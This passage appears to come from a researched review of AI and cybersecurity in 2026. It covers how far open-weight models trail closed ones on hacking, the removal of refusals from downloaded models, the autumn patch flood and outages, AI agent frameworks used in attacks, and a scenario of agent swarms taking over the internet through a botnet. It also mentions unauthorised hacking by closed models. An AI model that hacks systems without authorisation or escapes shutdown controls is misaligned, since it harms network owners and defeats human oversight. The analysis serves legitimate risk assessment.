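Kramer told CNN that open-source Chinese models would follow a few months after the American ones. Anthropic's researchers expected models like Mythos to be widely available in six to 12 months. Measurements later in the year were roughly consistent with both forecasts.

AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* estimated in July that the best open-weight models matched closed models released four to seven months earlier, down from six to ten months through most of 2025. In October, Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* put the gap at six to seven months, using Epoch AI's index of hacking benchmarks. The two estimates rely on different tests, so they don't show that the gap had widened again.

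The best open-weight model in October was GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Z.ai. Counting back the estimated lag of six to seven months gives March or April. Mythos Preview came out on 7 April and was far ahead of the trend, so the estimate is too coarse to show whether GLM-5.3 had caught up with it. But *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap* (Lee, 2026) found that GLM-5.3 could do some of the work that had made Mythos Preview stand out. It turned Firefox fixes that had not yet reached users into working exploits for about $1,000 each.

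On 8 December, AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reported that Kimi K3.1 Pro, made by the Chinese company Moonshot, did about as well as Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 on three new ranges with stronger defences than the old ones. Neither model completed AISI's hardest range. Moonshot had published its model's weights in November, so anyone could download a model with roughly the same ability about five months after Anthropic released Mythos 5 in June. In April, Lindner had guessed that an open-source equivalent of Mythos would take a year or two, which now looked too long.

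Open models were closer to the frontier in general ability than in hacking. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) calculated that Kimi K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind the best closed models on 3 December. The larger gap in hacking may come from the choice of tests, or from the unusually big jump that American models made on long attacks in the spring.

Moonshot had also tried to make its model worse at hacking. The Next Web reported in October that the company had removed material about cyberattacks from Kimi K3.1 Pro's training, which lowered its score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81%. The previous model had scored 33%, so Kimi K3.1 Pro kept more than four-fifths of the improvement. This fits Carlini and colleagues' claim that a model's hacking ability comes largely from general progress in coding and reasoning, which no company wants to remove. Someone with the weights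 could also try to train the model further on the missing material.

Refusals are even easier to remove from a downloaded model, and some open models hardly refuse to begin with. GLM-5.2 refused none of the offensive hacking tasks set by the non-profit SaferAI, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. The AI Kill Switch Act, introduced in Congress in July after the Hugging Face incident, would require AI companies to keep the ability to shut down or throttle their models. In an interview quoted in Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *OpenAI tightens controls on its new model over cybersecurity risks* (2026), Lieu, who supports the bill, defended it by pointing to unauthorised hacking by closed models. The bill would do little about open models, because a company cannot switch off a model that runs on somebody else's computer.

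OpenAI described GPT-6 Astra in September. If open-weight models stay four to seven months behind, one will match it between January and April 2027. AISI's decision to test without safeguards would then seem much less artificial, because attackers could run a comparable model without them.

### More than a thousand fixes in a month

The flood of patches predicted in the spring arrived. Richard Horne, the head of the NCSC, said on 3 November that major technology companies were fixing hundreds of vulnerabilities in a single update, and that the Linux kernel project had fixed more than a thousand in the previous month (Martin, 2026, *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*). The number of new CVEs had already risen sharply in the first half of the year. Some people called the autumn's run of serious disclosures "Black October".

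Counts of fixed flaws overstate the extra work for some people and understate it for others. Somebody who runs a Linux server installs one update whether it repairs ten flaws or two hundred, so their workload depends on how often urgent updates arrive and how much testing each one needs. The kernel's maintainers must handle each flaw separately, as Stenberg did at curl. A hospital that depends on hundreds of products from different makers is somewhere in between, because each maker may now be sending it updates more often.

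Updating more often also creates more chances to break something. Suppose one update in a thousand causes an outage. A company that installs 100 updates a year would average one outage every ten years, and one that installs 300 would average one about every three. If the rush cuts testing time enough to double the risk per update, the second company would average one every 20 months.

### The November outages

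In November, outages disrupted Microsoft, JPMorgan Chase, Apple, the National Security Agency and the Federal Aviation Administration, whose outage grounded flights for hours. Many people suspected an AI-driven attack. The American government said there was "zero" indication that the outages were linked or that criminals had caused them, according to the Associated Press report *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes* (Grantham-Philips, Chan and Huamani, 2026).

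AI may still have contributed indirectly. Grantham-Philips and colleagues describe organisations racing to patch flaws that AI tools had found, and say the rush can itself cause glitches. The US director of national intelligence attributed the NSA's outage to such patching. *Recent tech outages raise concerns over how agencies, businesses maintain critical systems* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reports a similar warning from former security officials about hurried fixes.

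Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, went further on American television in late November, saying that AI had made vulnerabilities much easier to find earlier that year and that organisations were now patching "at a pace we have never seen before", with less time to test their changes. He expected the risk of outages to last for months, especially in older systems (Silverman, 2026, *Microsoft President Warns of More Tech Outages in Coming Months*). Smith is well placed to know how fast companies are patching, but Microsoft had just had a global outage, and a worldwide upgrade is a less embarrassing explanation than a mistake by the company.

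The journalist Zack Whittaker, who has covered security for more than ten years, found the cluster of outages less remarkable. In *Outages keep piling up. Or are we just noticing them more?* (2026), he wrote that a big outage is almost never the result of a cyberattack, and blamed decades of neglect and underfunding. This is compatible with Smith's account, since old systems are the most likely to fail when someone changes them in a hurry.

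The NSA's outage is the only one of the five that an official tied to the rush to fix AI-found flaws. Nobody has shown that November had more outages than chance would produce. That would require counting similar failures in earlier months. The patch load was real and probably made outages more likely, but it's unclear how many of November's failures it caused.

The outages also complicate the advice from spring to patch faster. A company that reads about grounded aircraft may decide to test its updates for longer, even though attackers are taking less time to exploit the flaws those updates fix.

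### The rise that came late

For most of the year, attacks did not increase to match the record number of patches. In June, the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance that includes Britain and the United States, warned that AI would transform hacking within months. In late September, Martin reported that nobody had yet observed a rise in attacks comparable to the rise in patches. By 3 November, officials had still not seen a corresponding rise in exploitation, but Horne warned that day of a "real prospect of an unprecedented rise" in incidents in the coming months.

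Three weeks later, on 24 November, the NCSC reported "a marked rise" since September in attacks assisted by AI. Organisations in several sectors were reporting that attackers had used agent frameworks, which professional testers use to attack a client's network with permission. The NCSC singled out one called Artex, which was reportedly used in an October attack on the European Commission, according to *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026). The FBI had warned that both criminals and state-backed groups were using Artex.

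These two November statements can both be true. Some criminals may have switched tools without attacking more often, and better detection may explain part of the rise, as with CrowdStrike's 89%. The NCSC's warning, as Martin reports it, doesn't give the number of incidents, so the size of the rise is unknown.

The warning supports some of the spring's predictions better than others. The NCSC found that agents worked faster than people, searched exhaustively and were cheap to run at scale, much as CNN and Axios had reported in March. It attributed the low cost to combining the frameworks with either cheap open models or access to commercial models bought from illegal resellers. This is close to Klarich's prediction that attackers would have broad access to capable models by about mid-October.

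But the NCSC wrote that none of the weaknesses being exploited were new, that the tools gave a typical attacker no new capability, and that good security practice would prevent nearly everything it had seen. Kramer had predicted a tsunami of zero-days as well as published flaws, and these incidents showed no sign of the zero-days. They look much more like the FortiGate campaign repeated by more people.

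The agents were also noisy and therefore easy to detect, although the NCSC expected that future frameworks might be stealthier. Their noisiness is the best support so far for Matin's claim that defenders would catch brute-force attacks by agents. But this evidence covers only the attacks the NCSC knows about, which would not include those by quiet agents.

### What executives and experts said in the autumn

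Lior Div runs 7AI, a start-up that sells AI agents for investigating security alerts. In October, he told the trade outlet CRN that it had become clear hackers were using AI to attack companies, and that he had anticipated this when he started 7AI (Alspach, 2026, *7AI CEO Lior Div On Building Up A 'Generational Company'*). A related CRN headline quotes Div as saying businesses were "not crushed yet" by agentic attacks, and adds that the window is closing.

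"Not crushed yet" fairly describes what the NCSC was seeing that autumn. Palo Alto Networks' warning is harder to assess. The company had told its customers in May that their window to prepare was closing, and in October it was apparently still open. Without a date, or a description of what would happen once the window had closed, no one can say whether such a warning was right.

Div proposes to "fight fire with fire" by using AI agents for defence, with people supervising the agents instead of approving each step. Dave Chismon, a senior technical official at the NCSC, agreed about the threat but argued in September that AI would help attackers more than defenders for the time being, because autonomous defences were not yet mature enough to rely on. Defenders can't use AI as freely as attackers. If an attacker's agent crashes a server, the attacker can try another victim, but if a defender's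 agent shuts down the payroll system, it has caused the kind of damage it was meant to prevent. Chismon had no product to sell, and Cato, CrowdStrike and 7AI had published little independent evidence against his view.

In September, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, cited the Hugging Face incident and warned that within six to 12 months a swarm of agents could take over the internet through a persistent botnet (a network of hijacked computers) and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Ciaran Martin, a former head of the NCSC, called this "a thought experiment masquerading as an evidence-based warning", according to Brenner's (2026) CYBR.SEC.Media article, *AI Security Risks*.

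Ciaran Martin objected that the scenario required three decades of defences to be absent or to fail everywhere at once. These defences include divided networks, monitoring, protection on individual machines, and coordinated botnet takedowns. Amodei had also not explained how one swarm could keep control of so many different kinds of system. Brenner agreed, but still considered the incident serious because roughly 700 agents had coordinated the attack.

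The December test weakens part of this objection, because the automated defences on Zero Energy did not stop the models. But most of Ciaran Martin's list depends on people noticing an attack and responding to it, and Zero Energy had nobody doing either. Compromising one small network is also far less than keeping control of millions of machines while their owners try to clean them. The deadline for Amodei's forecast falls between March and September 2027.

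### Who changed their minds

Anthropic's public statements had become much more pessimistic. In April, Carlini and colleagues expected defenders to benefit more than attackers in the long run, after a difficult period of unspecified length. By September, Amodei was arguing that the whole industry should slow down so that safety practices could catch up, and OpenAI's Sam Altman supported the idea. The two positions may be consistent, since a difficult period can come before a good outcome, but in April nobody at Anthropic had publicly said that this period could mean losing the internet.

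AISI changed its forecasts in response to its own results. It had already shortened its estimate of how long hacking ability took to double, and in December, according to Thesis9, it said it had repeatedly revised its forecasts upwards during the year and saw no sign of a slowdown. The NCSC changed its description of the threat. After the test, it published a post titled *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026), using the same phrase, "step change", that Anthropic had used for Mythos in March. The NCSC's advice in November was still to do the basics well.

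After Black October, the AI researcher Nathan Lambert publicly reconsidered his position in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* (2026), asking whether the danger from open models had begun to materialise. He thought the strain on incident responders might be a sign that the system was working, because more people were now repairing the internet's software. He also expected the rise in vulnerabilities to take a long time to level off.

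The people selling defences mostly held to what they had said in the spring. Div presented the year as confirmation of the idea behind his company. In August, Kramer still wanted companies to control everything from one platform, but by then he was writing more about the companies' own agents than about the attackers he had warned CNN about.
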